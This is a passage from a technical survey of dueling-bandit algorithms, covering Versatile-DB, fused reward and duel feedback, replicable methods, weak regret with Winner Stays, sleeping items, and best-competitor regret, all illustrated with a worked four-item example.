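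Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, get around this by using bandit algorithms whose guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the payoffs. A short calculation then converts their regret into dueling regret. Suppose the left side plays item a and the right side plays item b. The left side loses with probability P(b,a) and the right side with probability P(a,b), which add up to 1. If each side had played item 1 against the same opponent, the probabilities would have been P(b,1) and P(a,1). The combined regret of the two sides is therefore

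1 − P(b,1) − P(a,1) = (P(1,b) − 1/2) + (P(1,a) − 1/2) = d(b) + d(a).

The average regret of a duel is half the sum of the two sides' regrets. Suppose the left side plays item 3 and the right side plays item 4. The left side loses a third of the time and would have lost a fifth of the time with item 1, so its regret is 0.133. The right side loses two thirds of the time and would have lost a third of the time with item 1, so its regret is 0.333. The average is 0.233, which is also the mean of d(3) and d(4).

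The calculation uses only reciprocity, so it holds without utilities or a ranking, even if the matrix changes in every round. Any bandit algorithm with a regret guarantee for adversarial payoffs can therefore be used for duels with the same guarantee. Researchers had already used the reduction for adversarial preferences, where it gives regret of order √(KT), and for utility-based models. Saha and Gaillard recognized that it could also give logarithmic regret for any fixed matrix with a Condorcet winner.

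For this they used an algorithm that Zimmert and Seldin had designed for both fixed and adversarial payoffs. Each side chooses its item at random, with lower probabilities for items that have lost more. It gets the result only for the item it chose, so it divides each loss by the probability of choosing that item. So a loss by an item with a 10% chance of being chosen counts ten times, which makes up for the rounds in which the item wasn't chosen.

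The resulting method, Versatile-DB, has two guarantees at once, and it doesn't need to know which setting it is in:

- For any sequence of matrices, its expected regret against the best single item in hindsight is at most 4√(KT) + 1.
- For a fixed matrix with a Condorcet winner, its expected regret is at most the sum of (4 log T + 12)/d(i) over the inferior items, plus smaller terms.

The logarithmic bound for a fixed matrix was the first under the Condorcet assumption to avoid both a K² term and the inverse square of the smallest gap, but its constants are large. In the four-item example, it is about 1,200 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 801 for the square-root bound. For a million rounds, it is about 1,650, compared with about 8,000 for the square-root bound. Komiyama's lower bound for a million rounds is 79, so RMED's guarantee is much tighter in very long games with fixed preferences.

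The method also tolerates tampering. If an adversary alters results by a total of C over the game, the bound rises by only 2C. An earlier method's bound, from 2021, rose by about K²C divided by the smallest gap.

In simulations with ten items and Plackett-Luce preferences, Versatile-DB had lower regret than RUCB, RMED and Double Thompson Sampling, though Double Thompson Sampling came close in some cases. Versatile-DB also did best when the researchers flipped 20% or 40% of the results at random. These tests provide little evidence of how it performs against an adversary, because random flipping produces another fixed matrix with the same best item and smaller gaps. Flipping 20% of results shrinks every gap to 60% of its original size, and flipping 40% shrinks it to 20%.

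Sparring also works with other bandit algorithms, as in Sparring SI-EXP3, which allows for items that are sometimes unavailable.

### Combining duels with direct rewards

Sometimes a learner can get both ratings and comparisons. For example, people who help train language models may score individual answers and also choose between pairs. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that, in every round, picks one item and sees its reward, and also picks a pair and sees which item wins. Its total regret is α times the regret from the rewards plus 1 − α times the average regret from the duels, where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The two kinds of feedback must rank the items in the same order, but they don't have to be related in any other way.

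Both kinds of evidence count toward ruling out an item. The cheapest approach is nevertheless to use only one of them for each item, whichever has the lower ratio of regret to information. If the best item is always the cheapest opponent, the regret for each inferior item is at least of order log T times the smaller of

α/(reward gap) and (1 − α)/(duel gap).

Suppose α = 1/2 and an item has a reward gap of 0.2 and a duel gap of 0.05. The two values are 2.5 and 10, so the learner should rule out this item through its rewards. Another item may be easier to rule out through duels.

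The learner starts without knowing the gaps, so it can't yet tell which kind of feedback to use for which item. ElimFusion, a simple method, explores with both and drops an item as soon as either rules it out. Because it spreads its duels evenly over all the remaining pairs, its regret bound has an extra factor of K in the part from duels. In each round, DecoFusion instead picks one kind of feedback at random to explore with and uses the other to play the current best item. When it explores with duels, it chooses the opponent as RMED1 does. DecoFusion's regret matches the simplified lower bound up to a constant. In one simulation with α = 1/2, ElimFusion's regret was about 41 times DecoFusion's.

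If one kind of feedback adds no regret, DecoFusion's regret doesn't grow with T. When α = 0, only the duels count toward regret, so the learner can explore through rewards without adding any and play its best item against itself in the duels. A learner with only duels can't do this, because dueling the best item against itself adds no regret but provides no information.

### Making the same choices twice

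All these algorithms choose each pair based on earlier results, so two runs on the same matrix will soon compare different items. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check a result by repeating the experiment with new users. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, require two runs to choose the same pair in every round with probability at least 1 − ρ. Both runs use the same random numbers within the algorithm, but their duel results are independent.

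Their algorithms modify Beat the Mean by dropping items only at certain checkpoints and by rounding the estimated averages, before each decision, to a randomly placed grid that both runs share. Suppose the runs estimate an item's average as 0.571 and 0.574, and the grid spacing is 0.03. The two values round differently only if a boundary falls between them, which has a probability of 0.003/0.03, or 10%. If all the rounded values agree, both runs drop the same items and then play the same pairs.

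Halving the chance of disagreement at a given spacing requires estimates that are twice as close, which takes four times as many duels. Regret therefore grows with 1/ρ². All the rounded estimates have to share the allowance of ρ, so regret also grows with the square of their number. Under strong transitivity, the best item always has the highest average, so the algorithm can drop several items at once and needs only about K log T estimates. Its regret is of order

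(K²/ρ²) × the sum of 1/d(i) over the inferior items,

apart from logarithmic factors. Under relaxed transitivity, it can safely drop only one item at a time and needs about K² log T estimates, so K² becomes K⁴, with a further factor of γ⁸. For four items and ρ = 0.2, K²/ρ² is 400 and K⁴/ρ² is 6,400. Nobody knows whether any increase with K is necessary, because no existing lower bound for replicable bandits depends on K.

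In simulations with five items and ρ = 0.2, the two new algorithms agreed throughout in more than 80% of paired runs, while the original Beat the Mean never did. Deb and colleagues then had a language model write six kinds of summary, for three audiences at two lengths, and had another copy of the model compare them. With ρ = 0.25, the strong-transitivity algorithm agreed in 79.5% of paired runs, compared with 29% without rounding. The researchers tuned the width of the confidence intervals in these experiments, so the results don't show how many duels the theoretical guarantee would require.

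## When one good item in the pair is enough

Under weak regret, a learner can keep testing challengers against the best item without adding regret. Its total weak regret can therefore stay below a fixed limit however many comparisons it makes, while average regret has to grow with log T.

In the lower bound by Komiyama and colleagues, each unit of information showing that an item is inferior adds to average regret. Under weak regret it need not add anything, because the best item beats every other item and can always serve as the opponent. In the four-item example, the coefficient of log T drops from 5.74 to zero.

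The learner still incurs regret in the rounds before the best item first enters the pair, and in any later stretch after chance losses remove it. While the best item is in the pair, the learner keeps collecting evidence without incurring regret, so the chance of another removal can shrink by a constant factor at each stage. The total expected regret from future removals is then finite.

### Winner Stays, step by step

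Winner Stays gives each item a score, its wins minus its losses, and always plays the two items with the highest scores. It breaks ties in favor of items from the previous duel, and otherwise at random.

In the four-item example, all scores start at zero. Suppose the algorithm draws items 3 and 4 and item 3 wins, so their scores become 1 and −1. Items 1 and 2 still have 0, and suppose item 1 is the next challenger. Items 3 and 1 now play until one has a score of 2 and the other has −1. From here, item 3 needs to get one win ahead and item 1 needs to get two ahead. Item 1 wins each duel with probability 2/3, so it wins the match with probability 4/7.

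If item 1 does, it has 2 points when it meets item 2, which has 0. To win, item 2 must get three wins ahead before item 1 gets one ahead, which happens about 15% of the time. If item 1 wins, it finishes this pass through the items with 3 points, while every other item has −1, and it starts the next pass with a larger lead.

In match k of pass n, a challenger must get K(n − 1) + k wins ahead, while the incumbent still needs to get only one ahead. If item 2 is the first challenger in a pass, its chance of replacing item 1 is 7% in pass 2, 2% in pass 3, and about six in a million in pass 10.

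A large lead also protects an inferior incumbent, but not indefinitely. If item 2 is the incumbent, item 1 wins their match with probability at least 1/4 however far behind it starts, because it wins more duels than it loses. If item 1 loses the match, it gets another chance in the next pass. However, such a match can take a number of duels proportional to the incumbent's lead, and inferior items may also play long matches against each other.

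Once item 1 is far ahead, a match takes about 7 duels against item 2, 3 against item 3 and 1.7 against item 4. These duels add no weak regret, but each match adds about 0.25 to average regret, so average regret grows by roughly 640 every 10,000 rounds.

### Bounds and experiments

Chen and Frazier bound the expected number of rounds in which neither item is the best one. Let p be the winning probability of the better item in the most even pair, and let s = 2p − 1. If the matrix has a Condorcet winner, the number is at most

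K/s² + pK²/s³.

If it also has a total ordering, the number is at most

K/s² + 2p³K(log K + 1)/s⁶.

The second bound grows more slowly with K but much faster as the smallest gap shrinks. In the four-item example, p = 4/7 and s = 1/7, so the first bound is about 3,300 rounds and the second about 419,000. The first bound also applies to ranked items, so the K log K result doesn't improve on it here. With the same p, the K log K result is smaller only for more than about 1,900 items.

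In a simulation with 50 items, where the better item in each pair won 80% of the time, Winner Stays found the best item after about 500 duels. RUCB's weak regret was still growing almost linearly when the simulation ended. Winner Stays took about as long with 100 Las Vegas restaurants, using 49 users' tastes that Chen and Frazier had estimated from Yelp reviews.

A second version of Winner Stays is meant for strong regret. After pass n, it plays the current winner against itself for about βⁿ rounds, where β is a constant above 1, and then begins the next pass. Its binary strong regret grows with log T. In tests with 16 kinds of sushi and with five search rankers, it had lower regret than seven other algorithms, including RUCB and RMED.

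That result depends on β. With the search rankers, values from 1.05 to 1.2 did better than RUCB and RMED, but 1.01 and 1.5 did worse. The guarantee requires β to be below p/(1 − p), which the learner doesn't know. In the sushi data, one kind beats another with probability only 0.512, so β would have to be below 1.05. Chen and Frazier used 1.1, so the guarantee doesn't cover their good result on sushi.

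### Shorter matches and changing preferences

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022) change how long matches last in the Beat the Winner Reset algorithm, from *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*. Challengers wait in a queue, and the first item to win a target number of comparisons wins the match. The target rises slowly while the incumbent keeps winning and returns to its starting value when the incumbent loses. In the four-item example, the target is 132 wins in an incumbent's first match and 328 in its tenth.

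The expected number of rounds in which the best item is not in the pair is at most 20K·log K/Δ², where Δ is the best item's smallest gap. The bound requires only that a Condorcet winner exists, and near-ties between inferior items don't affect it. However, setting the targets requires knowing Δ.

Bounded weak regret also relies on a fixed preference matrix. If the preferences change at unknown times that divide the game into M periods, the bound for Beat the Winner Reset becomes 21KM·log(K + T)/Δ². The bound depends on the horizon T again because an incumbent with a long winning streak has a high target, which delays the new best item. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* proves a bound of order √(KT log K) for preferences that an adversary can change in every round, defining the best item as the one that does best against a random opponent.

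### Which gaps matter

*On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Carpentier and colleagues, 2024) proves the first lower bound for gap-weighted weak regret. The bound covers matrices in which the best item beats every other item by the same gap Δ and no other gap is larger. For any algorithm, at least one of these matrices leads to weak regret of order K/Δ, provided there are at least six items and the game is long enough. Roughly, finding the best item takes K/Δ² duels, and each duel without it adds at least Δ to the regret.

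The paper's first algorithm, WR-TINF, matches this bound. Like Versatile-DB, it chooses items at random, with lower probabilities for those that have lost more. It begins each round with two trial draws. If they differ, it makes two new draws from the same probabilities and plays those items. If they are the same, the probabilities may have become too concentrated on one item, so it draws the first item as usual and the second from a flatter distribution, in which each probability is raised to the power 2/3 and rescaled. This can raise an item's chance of being drawn from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The extra exploration adds little regret because the first item is usually the favorite.

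The second algorithm, WR-EXP3-IX, looks for strong opponents instead. It puts one item in the first position and uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to find the opponent that beats it most often. When the item has lost clearly enough, the next item replaces it. After each full pass through the items, the algorithm doubles the evidence it requires to replace an item. Every inferior item eventually loses enough to be replaced, but the best item may never do so. In that case, the algorithm keeps the best item in the first position forever and adds no more weak regret.

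To compare the two guarantees, suppose the best item beats each of the others by a gap of Δ, and each of the others loses to its strongest opponent by a gap of D. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for WR-TINF is K/Δ and the bound for WR-EXP3-IX is K²Δ/D². With 100 items and D = 0.4:

| Best item's gap Δ | WR-TINF | WR-EXP3-IX |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 6,250 |
| 0.04 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
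| 0.01 | 10,000 | 625 |

WR-EXP3-IX has the better bound when D is more than √K times Δ. Since no gap exceeds 1/2, with 100 items this requires Δ to be below 0.05. Under strong stochastic transitivity the condition never holds, because the best item is always the strongest opponent.

None of the three simulations in the paper tests this case. In all of them, no opponent beats an item by a larger margin than the best item does, so WR-TINF has the better bound. Yet WR-EXP3-IX and Winner Stays did better with 30 items, and WR-TINF outperformed them only in the largest test, with 400 items. For a moderate number of items, the constants that the bounds leave out can matter more than the growth rates.

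### One tournament for three goals

Wang and Ding use the same search for the best item whether the goal is identification, low weak regret or low strong regret. The learner starts with any item as champion and divides the others into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With 256 items, the last block contains 128. The learner holds a knockout tournament within each block, and the winner plays the current champion. In the four-item example, a learner that starts with item 4 might first play it against item 3, then play item 1 against item 2, and finally play the two winners against each other.

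The learner keeps the number of duels linear in K by dividing half of its permitted probability of error among the block tournaments in proportion to block size, and the other half equally among the matches with the champion. With 256 items and a permitted error of 10%, the largest block gets 2.5%, while the block of two gets only 0.04%, so the strictest tests involve very few items. If every block had an equal share, the total number of duels would grow as K log log K.

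What the learner does next depends on its goal:

- For identification, it names the champion and stops.
- For weak regret, it runs the search with a permitted error of 1/4, then tests the champion against every other item. If any of them seem to beat it, they and the champion play a knockout tournament. The learner repeats this indefinitely, cutting the permitted error to a quarter each time.
- For strong regret with a known horizon, it runs the search with a permitted error of 1/(T + 1) and then plays the champion against itself. If the horizon is unknown, it alternates between more careful searches and longer runs of self-duels.

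Δ now stands for the smallest gap between any two items. The expected number of rounds without the best item is of order (K/Δ²)·log(1/Δ) and does not depend on T. Binary strong regret is of order (K/Δ²)·log T for a fixed Δ. Wang and Ding prove that this growth in K and T is unavoidable when all gaps are equal. The same upper bound holds for average regret.

The blocks don't seem to save any duels. A plain knockout tournament with the same pairwise tests also has a linear bound, and with 256 items it averaged 10,650 duels, compared with 12,730 for the block search. Starting the block search from the best item made almost no difference to its length.

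### Near-ties between inferior items

The more serious weakness is the dependence on the smallest gap in the whole matrix. Suppose item 1 beats each of three others with probability 0.8, but item 2 beats item 3 with probability 0.501. If the first search wrongly names item 2, the learner has to test it against item 3. It takes about 19 million duels to narrow the confidence interval to the size of that gap. Every one of them adds weak regret, and the result hardly matters, because neither item is the best.

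If the learner knows a lower bound on the best item's gaps, it can cap the number of duels in every match. In this example, a bound of 0.3 caps the same match at 31 duels. Matches that involve item 1 are still reliable. Wang and Ding measured the effect with 256 items over a million rounds. The table gives the average number of rounds that did not include the best item, for matrices in which the other items beat one another in cycles.

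| Best item's gap | Gap between the others | Wang and Ding, gap unknown | Wang and Ding, best item's gap known | WR-TINF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 11,100 | 3,300 | 15,100 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 48,100 | 6,100 | 14,900 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 229,000 | 7,700 | 15,100 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 8,200 | 15,100 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 48,100 | 32,200 | 468,000 |

In the fourth row, the first search hadn't finished after a million rounds when the gap was unknown. Near-ties between inferior items don't affect WR-TINF, but it does much worse when the best item is nearly tied with the others.

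When the items form a ranking, the original Winner Stays can perform far better than its bounds or these results suggest. In a test with 256 ranked items, where the better item always won with probability 0.8, it averaged about 530 rounds without the best item, while Wang and Ding's method averaged 19,000. In a ranking, the best item can enter the pair early and stay there, whereas most duels in a knockout tournament are between inferior items. With cycles among the inferior items, Winner Stays averaged 18,100 rounds and varied widely between runs, while Wang and Ding's method averaged 11,100 and varied little.

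### The second item

The pairs (1,2) and (1,4) both have a weak regret of zero, so an algorithm can show either one forever. How often each challenger appears depends on the rules for ending a match. Once item 1 is far ahead, Winner Stays pairs it with item 2 in 60% of rounds, item 3 in 26% and item 4 in 14%, because close matches last longer. Under Beat the Winner Reset, where a match ends when one item reaches a target number of wins, the shares are roughly 39%, 33% and 28%. Users see item 4, the worst item, about twice as often as under Winner Stays, but weak regret is zero in both cases.

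This may not matter if all the duels come from one person, as in Chen and Frazier's restaurant example, because item 1 is then that person's favorite. If the duels come from many users, item 1 is only the most popular choice. Suppose each user has a fixed ranking of the four items, drawn from the Plackett-Luce model. The favorite is then item 1 for 40% of users, item 2 for 30%, item 3 for 20% and item 4 for 10%. The pair (1,2) includes the favorite of 70% of users, while (1,4) and (2,3) each include the favorite of only 50%. But weak regret is zero for both (1,2) and (1,4), and 0.071 for (2,3). A learner that has to find a good second item therefore needs a target that covers both places in the pair.

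## Competing with the best available item

The second-best item also matters when the best one is unavailable. A restaurant may be closed, a website may be down, or a hospital may have run out of a drug, and the learner must then find the best of what remains. Saha and Gaillard were the first to study duels with unavailable items, which bandit researchers call sleeping items.

In each round, an adversary reveals which items are available, and the learner picks two of them, possibly the same one twice. The preference matrix never changes, but the adversary can choose any sequence of sets. The regret in a round is the best available item's average gap over the two chosen items. Suppose items 2, 3 and 4 of the four-item example are available, and the learner plays item 3 against item 4. Item 2 has gaps of 0.1 and 0.25 over them, so the regret is 0.175. If item 1 had also been available, the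 regret of the same duel would have been 0.233.

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Arriving Arms* (2026) studies ordinary bandits whose set of arms only grows, and explains why the target has to change from round to round. The arm that is best at the end may have been absent earlier, so comparing the learner with it in every round could overstate what any learner can achieve. Arms can also disappear for good, as in mortal bandits, or become unavailable for a fixed period after each use, as in blocking bandits. *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits* (2026) lists these as separate problems.

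Saha and Gaillard assume a total ordering of the items, so every subset has a best item. Assuming only a Condorcet winner isn't enough, because the adversary can remove it and leave items that beat one another in a cycle.

### Every pair has to be learned

Saha and Gaillard prove that, for any learner whose regret grows slowly on every problem of this kind, some sequence of available sets leads to expected regret of at least order

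log T × the sum, over all pairs of items that aren't tied, of 1/(the better item's gap over the other).

In the proof, the adversary divides the game into equal stretches and offers a single pair in each. With four items, the order is (1,2), (1,3), (1,4), (2,3), (2,4), (3,4). Within a stretch, the learner faces an ordinary dueling bandit with two items, where regret must grow at least as fast as log T divided by the gap. Each stretch is shorter than T, but if T is at least K⁴, this reduces the logarithm by at most half. A learner that doesn't learn which item in a pair is better risks large regret, because the adversary could offer only that pair for the rest of the game.

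The order of the pairs matters. If the adversary offered (1,2), then (2,3), then (1,3), the learner could deduce the third result from the first two. Starting with all of item 1's duels prevents this, because the learner can't infer how the other items rank from the fact that item 1 beats them all.

In an ordinary bandit, every pull of arm 3 improves the estimate of its average payoff, which the learner can then compare with any other arm's. The corresponding lower bound therefore includes only the gaps between neighbors in the ranking. Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret Bounds for Sleeping Experts and Bandits*, give algorithms that come close to the best possible regret in that setting. If we use the gaps from the four-item example in both formulas, the coefficients of log T are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

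| | Pairs that count | Sum of 1/gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit | (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) | 14 + 10 + 6 = 30 |
| Dueling bandit | All six | 14 + 6 + 3.3 + 10 + 4 + 6 = 43.3 |

Saha and Gaillard describe the dueling problem as K times harder. This is the right order when all gaps are equal, since the exact ratio is then K/2. In the example, the ratio is only 1.4, because pairs that are far apart in the ranking have large gaps and add little to the sum. With 100 items scored 100, 99 and so on down to 1, the ratio is 4.2.

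We can get the constant by applying the formula of Komiyama and colleagues to each stretch. The six pairs then give a lower bound of about 10.6·log T, compared with 5.74·log T when all four items are always available.

The lower bound assumes that the learner knows only that a total ordering exists. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a higher-ranked item does at least as well against every opponent. The learner could then rank items 2 and 3 without ever comparing them directly, by using their records against item 1, which they beat 43% and 33% of the time. Under the Plackett-Luce model, it could calculate P(2,3) by multiplying odds. The proof doesn't apply to a learner that can make either assumption, because the early stretches would reveal much of what it needs for the later ones.

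### Confidence bounds for available items

Saha and Gaillard's first algorithm, SlDB-UCB, adapts RUCB. It keeps an optimistic estimate of how often each item beats each other one, and uses these estimates in three steps:

1. For each available item, it counts how many other available items that item could still beat, meaning that its optimistic estimate is above 1/2.
2. The items with the highest count become candidates, and the learner picks one of them at random.
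3. As the opponent, it picks the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate against the first item. An item's estimate against itself is 1/2.

Suppose item 1 is unavailable, and earlier duels have shown that item 4 loses to items 2 and 3 but haven't settled which of those two is better. Items 2 and 3 could each still beat both other available items, while item 4 could beat neither, so items 2 and 3 are the candidates and play each other. Once their duels show that item 2 is better, it is the only candidate and plays itself.

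RUCB's allowance for uncertainty grows with the round number, while SlDB-UCB's depends on the number of duels between the two items and on a fixed permitted probability of error, δ. SlDB-UCB therefore doesn't retest a pair just because time has passed, and its regret bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, doesn't depend on T.

The theorem limits how often the learner plays item i against a lower-ranked item j. For each item k that could be the best available in such a round, from item 1 down to item i itself, it allows a number of duels proportional to 1/(k's smaller gap over i and j)². When k is item i, only the gap over j counts. The theorem then adds these allowances together. If all gaps equal Δ, the sum over all pairs has (K−1)K(K+1)/6 terms, so the regret bound is of order

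K³·log(1/δ)/Δ²,

apart from logarithms of K and 1/Δ. Saha and Gaillard give the same K³ in their introduction, but Gaillard and colleagues later quote the bound with K².

The theorem gives K³, but its proof supports K². The proof shows that whenever the learner plays i against j while k is the best available item, the total number of duels between i and j is still within k's allowance, even counting duels from rounds in which another item was best. The total is therefore limited by the largest allowance rather than the sum of all of them. With 100 items and equal gaps, this makes the bound about 34 times smaller.

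Even so, the guarantee is of little use in short games. For the four-item example with δ = 0.1 and the algorithm's width parameter α set to 1, the theorem limits regret to about 100,000, but no learner could have a regret above 3,000 in 10,000 rounds.

### Adding up the evidence

The second algorithm, SlDB-ED, is based on RMED. It adds up the evidence that an item isn't the best, but counts only defeats by items available in the current round. Suppose item 3 has lost 67 of 100 duels against item 1 and 60 of 100 against item 2. The evidence against it is 5.9 + 2.0 = 7.9 when both are available, and 2.0 when item 1 is missing.

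The learner first tries each pair once, when both items are available. After that, it chooses a favorite, a candidate and an opponent much as RMED does, but considers only available items and picks the candidate at random. An item remains a candidate if the evidence against it exceeds the evidence against the favorite by at most α·log t, where t is the round number.

With α = 4K, the expected regret in long games is at most of order

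K·log T × the sum, over neighbors in the ranking, of 1/gap.

Only neighbors appear in this bound because an item's defeats by different opponents count together, much like pulls of the same arm in an ordinary bandit. The factor of K comes from the high threshold for dropping an item. In the example, the coefficient of log T is 4 × 30 = 120, compared with 43.3 in the lower bound. When all gaps are equal, the two bounds have the same order.

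The threshold is very conservative. In round 10,000 with four items, it is 147, while RMED's is about 10. Reaching 147 would take about 14,400 duels between items 1 and 2, so item 2 would typically remain a candidate throughout a 10,000-round game.

The full bound also depends on which items appear together. If items 1 and 2 are both available in only 100 rounds, choosing item 2 in all of them adds at most 7.1 to the regret. The learner doesn't need to find out which is better, and the bound includes no regret for finding out. Earlier guarantees for ordinary bandits covered only the worst sequence of sets.

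For the worst possible gaps, the bound grows as K·T^(2/3). This rate comes from a term of order K³/Δ², independent of T, that accounts for rounds in which early results point to the wrong item. Saha and Gaillard left open whether a √T rate was possible, and Gaillard and colleagues later achieved it with a different algorithm.

Saha and Gaillard also raise a doubt about RMED because they could not follow one step of its proof, which considers every possible subset of items. As they understand it, the step would require an initial exploration period that grows exponentially with K, whereas Komiyama and colleagues state that this period stays constant. Saha and Gaillard's own proof considers items one at a time, and its bound also holds when every item is always available.

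### Simulations with random availability

No other algorithm existed for this problem, so Saha and Gaillard compared their two methods with each other. They used Plackett-Luce preferences and made each of ten items available with probability 1/2 in every round. Regret was lowest when half the items had a score of 1 and half had 0.5, and highest when the scores ran from 1 down to 0.1 in equal steps. Items with equal scores are interchangeable, so the first case requires much less learning. SlDB-UCB did slightly better than SlDB-ED, although with 20 or 40 items its results generally varied more between runs.

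The researchers then correlated the availability of some items. Regret was lower when items that tended to be available together formed three separate groups than when the groups overlapped. Overlapping groups produced more varied sets of available items.

In another test, every pair had the same gap, and the researchers recorded the highest regret over 100 gap sizes. Over 20,000 rounds, this maximum grew roughly as T^(2/3) for SlDB-ED and slightly more slowly for SlDB-UCB. The SlDB-UCB result is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. With the stated settings (α = 0.51 and δ = 1/T), the allowance for uncertainty stays above 1/2 until a pair has played about 1,900 duels. Until then, the learner can't rule out either item, even one that has lost every duel. With 45 pairs sharing 20,000 rounds, few if any would reach 1,900 duels, so the simulations probably used narrower intervals.

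All the tests drew the available sets at random. None used the sequence from the lower bound, so they don't show how either method performs against an adversary.

### Two meanings of "best available"

Regret against the best available item can be defined in two ways. External regret compares the learner with a single item, counting only the rounds when that item was available, and the learner does well if this regret is low for every item. Ordering regret compares the learner in every round with the highest available item in the best fixed ranking. Saha and Gaillard's regret is a form of ordering regret.

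Gaillard and colleagues use an ordinary bandit with three items to show how much the two can differ. The learner incurs a loss of 1, 2 or 3 each time it chooses item 1, 2 or 3, respectively. Items 1 and 2 are available in the first half of the game, and items 2 and 3 in the second half. The learner chooses item 1 throughout the first half and item 3 throughout the second.

| Compared with | Rounds counted | Learner's cost | Item's cost | External regret |
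|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | First half | T/2 | T/2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | All | 2T | 2T | 0 |
| Item 3 | Second half | 3T/2 | 3T/2 | 0 |

The external regret is zero for every item, even though the learner chose the worse of the two available items in half the rounds. Compared with item 2, the learner incurs less loss in the first half and more in the second, and these differences cancel. The ranking 1, 2, 3 would have incurred a total loss of T/2 + T = 3T/2, so the ordering regret is T/2.

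The same thing can happen with duels. Suppose items 1 and 2 of the four-item example are available for 7,000 rounds, and then items 2 and 3 for 5,000. A learner plays item 1 against itself in the first period and item 3 against itself in the second. Compared with always playing item 2, the learner gains 7,000 × 0.071 = 500 and then loses 5,000 × 0.1 = 500, so its external regret is zero, but its ordering regret is 500.

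If each item has a fixed average loss, low ordering regret implies low external regret, because the best available item has an average loss no higher than that of any other available item. The main advantage of external regret is that a learner can keep it low even when an adversary controls both the losses and the available sets. Keeping ordering regret low in that case is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect an efficient algorithm to exist.

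Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, bound external regret by about √(TA log K), where A is the largest number of items available in any round. The best earlier bound was K times larger, and no algorithm can do better than order √(TA). But they prove that any algorithm with the best possible worst-case bound can have regret against some item that grows in proportion to the number of rounds that item was available. For example, if an item is available in 1,000 of a million rounds, a learner could never choose it and still satisfy the bound, because √T is also 1,000.

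Ordering regret has its own weakness when an item's value depends on what else is available. Gaillard and colleagues give the example of an online shop, where one ingredient of a recipe is less useful if another is out of stock. In one of their simulations, item 1 was better than item 2 and item 2 was better than item 3, but item 3 was better than item 1 when only those two were available. The best fixed ranking then has an average loss of 0.25 per round, while choosing the best item separately for each set has no loss. This cannot happen in Saha and Gaillard's setting, because the fixed matrix and total ordering ensure that one ranking gives the best choice for every set.

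## Recommending two different items

An item can also be unavailable because it is already on the screen. A film site with room for two suggestions has no reason to show the same film twice, but most of the algorithms described so far are designed to end up doing that. Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021), in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, rule out self-duels in their simulations of educational experiments, because researchers are unlikely to ask people to compare an option with itself.

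When self-duels are banned, average regret no longer works as a target. In the four-item example, the lowest average regret comes from playing item 1 against item 2, which adds 0.071/2 = 0.036 per round, or 357 over 10,000 rounds. Even a learner that knows the whole preference matrix from the start can't do better. Every learner's regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and no logarithmic or square-root guarantee is possible. Saxena and colleagues still score their methods by the sum of the two gaps. This compares the methods fairly because they all face the same minimum, but steadily growing regret no longer means that a method has failed to learn.

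*Beyond Numeric Rewards* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with language models used as dueling learners. GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview treated self-duels as impossible even when the prompt explicitly asked for them. When the items had a consistent ranking, GPT-4 Turbo had lower weak regret than the standard algorithms because it soon included the best item in its duels. But it kept comparing the same few top items, so its average regret kept growing. For a site that must show two different films, this behavior could be close to ideal.

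One way around the problem is to recommend a single item. In *Recycling History* (Sankagiri, Etesami and colleagues, 2025), the user tries one recommended item and then compares it with an item from their own history. In simulations, this could lead to much lower regret than comparing only items recommended together. But a site with two places to fill still needs a different target. Weak regret is unsuitable because it doesn't count the weaker item.

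### Comparing each item with its strongest opponent

Gaillard and colleagues suggest a measure that takes the restriction into account. Each round comes with a set of allowed pairs, and item k is an allowed opponent of item i if the two form an allowed pair. When the learner picks i and j, the best-competitor regret is

1/2 × [(the highest P(k,i) among i's allowed opponents k) + (the highest P(k,j) among j's allowed opponents k) − 1].

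Suppose the learner may pick any two different items, and it picks items 2 and 4. Item 1 is the strongest opponent of both. It beats item 2 with probability 0.571 and item 4 with probability 0.8, so the regret is (0.571 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.186.

This regret is never negative. Item j is one of i's allowed opponents, so i's strongest allowed opponent beats i with probability at least P(j,i). Likewise, j's strongest allowed opponent beats j with probability at least P(i,j). By reciprocity, P(j,i) + P(i,j) = 1, so the two highest probabilities add up to at least 1. Their sum is 1, and the regret is zero, exactly when each item is the other's strongest allowed opponent, possibly tied with others.

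We can also read the formula as the average gain from two replacements. If we keep item 2 and replace item 4 with item 1, the best allowed alternative, the chance of beating item 2 rises from 0.25 to 0.571. If we instead keep item 4 and replace item 2 with item 1, the chance of beating item 4 rises from 0.75 to 0.8. The mean of the two increases is again 0.186. A pair has zero regret when neither replacement would help, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

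If self-duels are allowed, item 1's strongest opponent is itself, which wins with probability 1/2, and the formula reduces to average regret. If the learner can pick any two available items, including the same one twice, the formula reduces to Saha and Gaillard's regret against the best available item.

### The six pairs compared

In the four-item example, there are six pairs of different items:

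| Pair | Best-competitor regret | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 0 | 0.036 | 0 |
| (1,3) | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0 |
| (1,4) | 0.114 | 0.150 | 0 |
| (2,3) | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| (2,4) | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.071 |
| (3,4) | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.167 |

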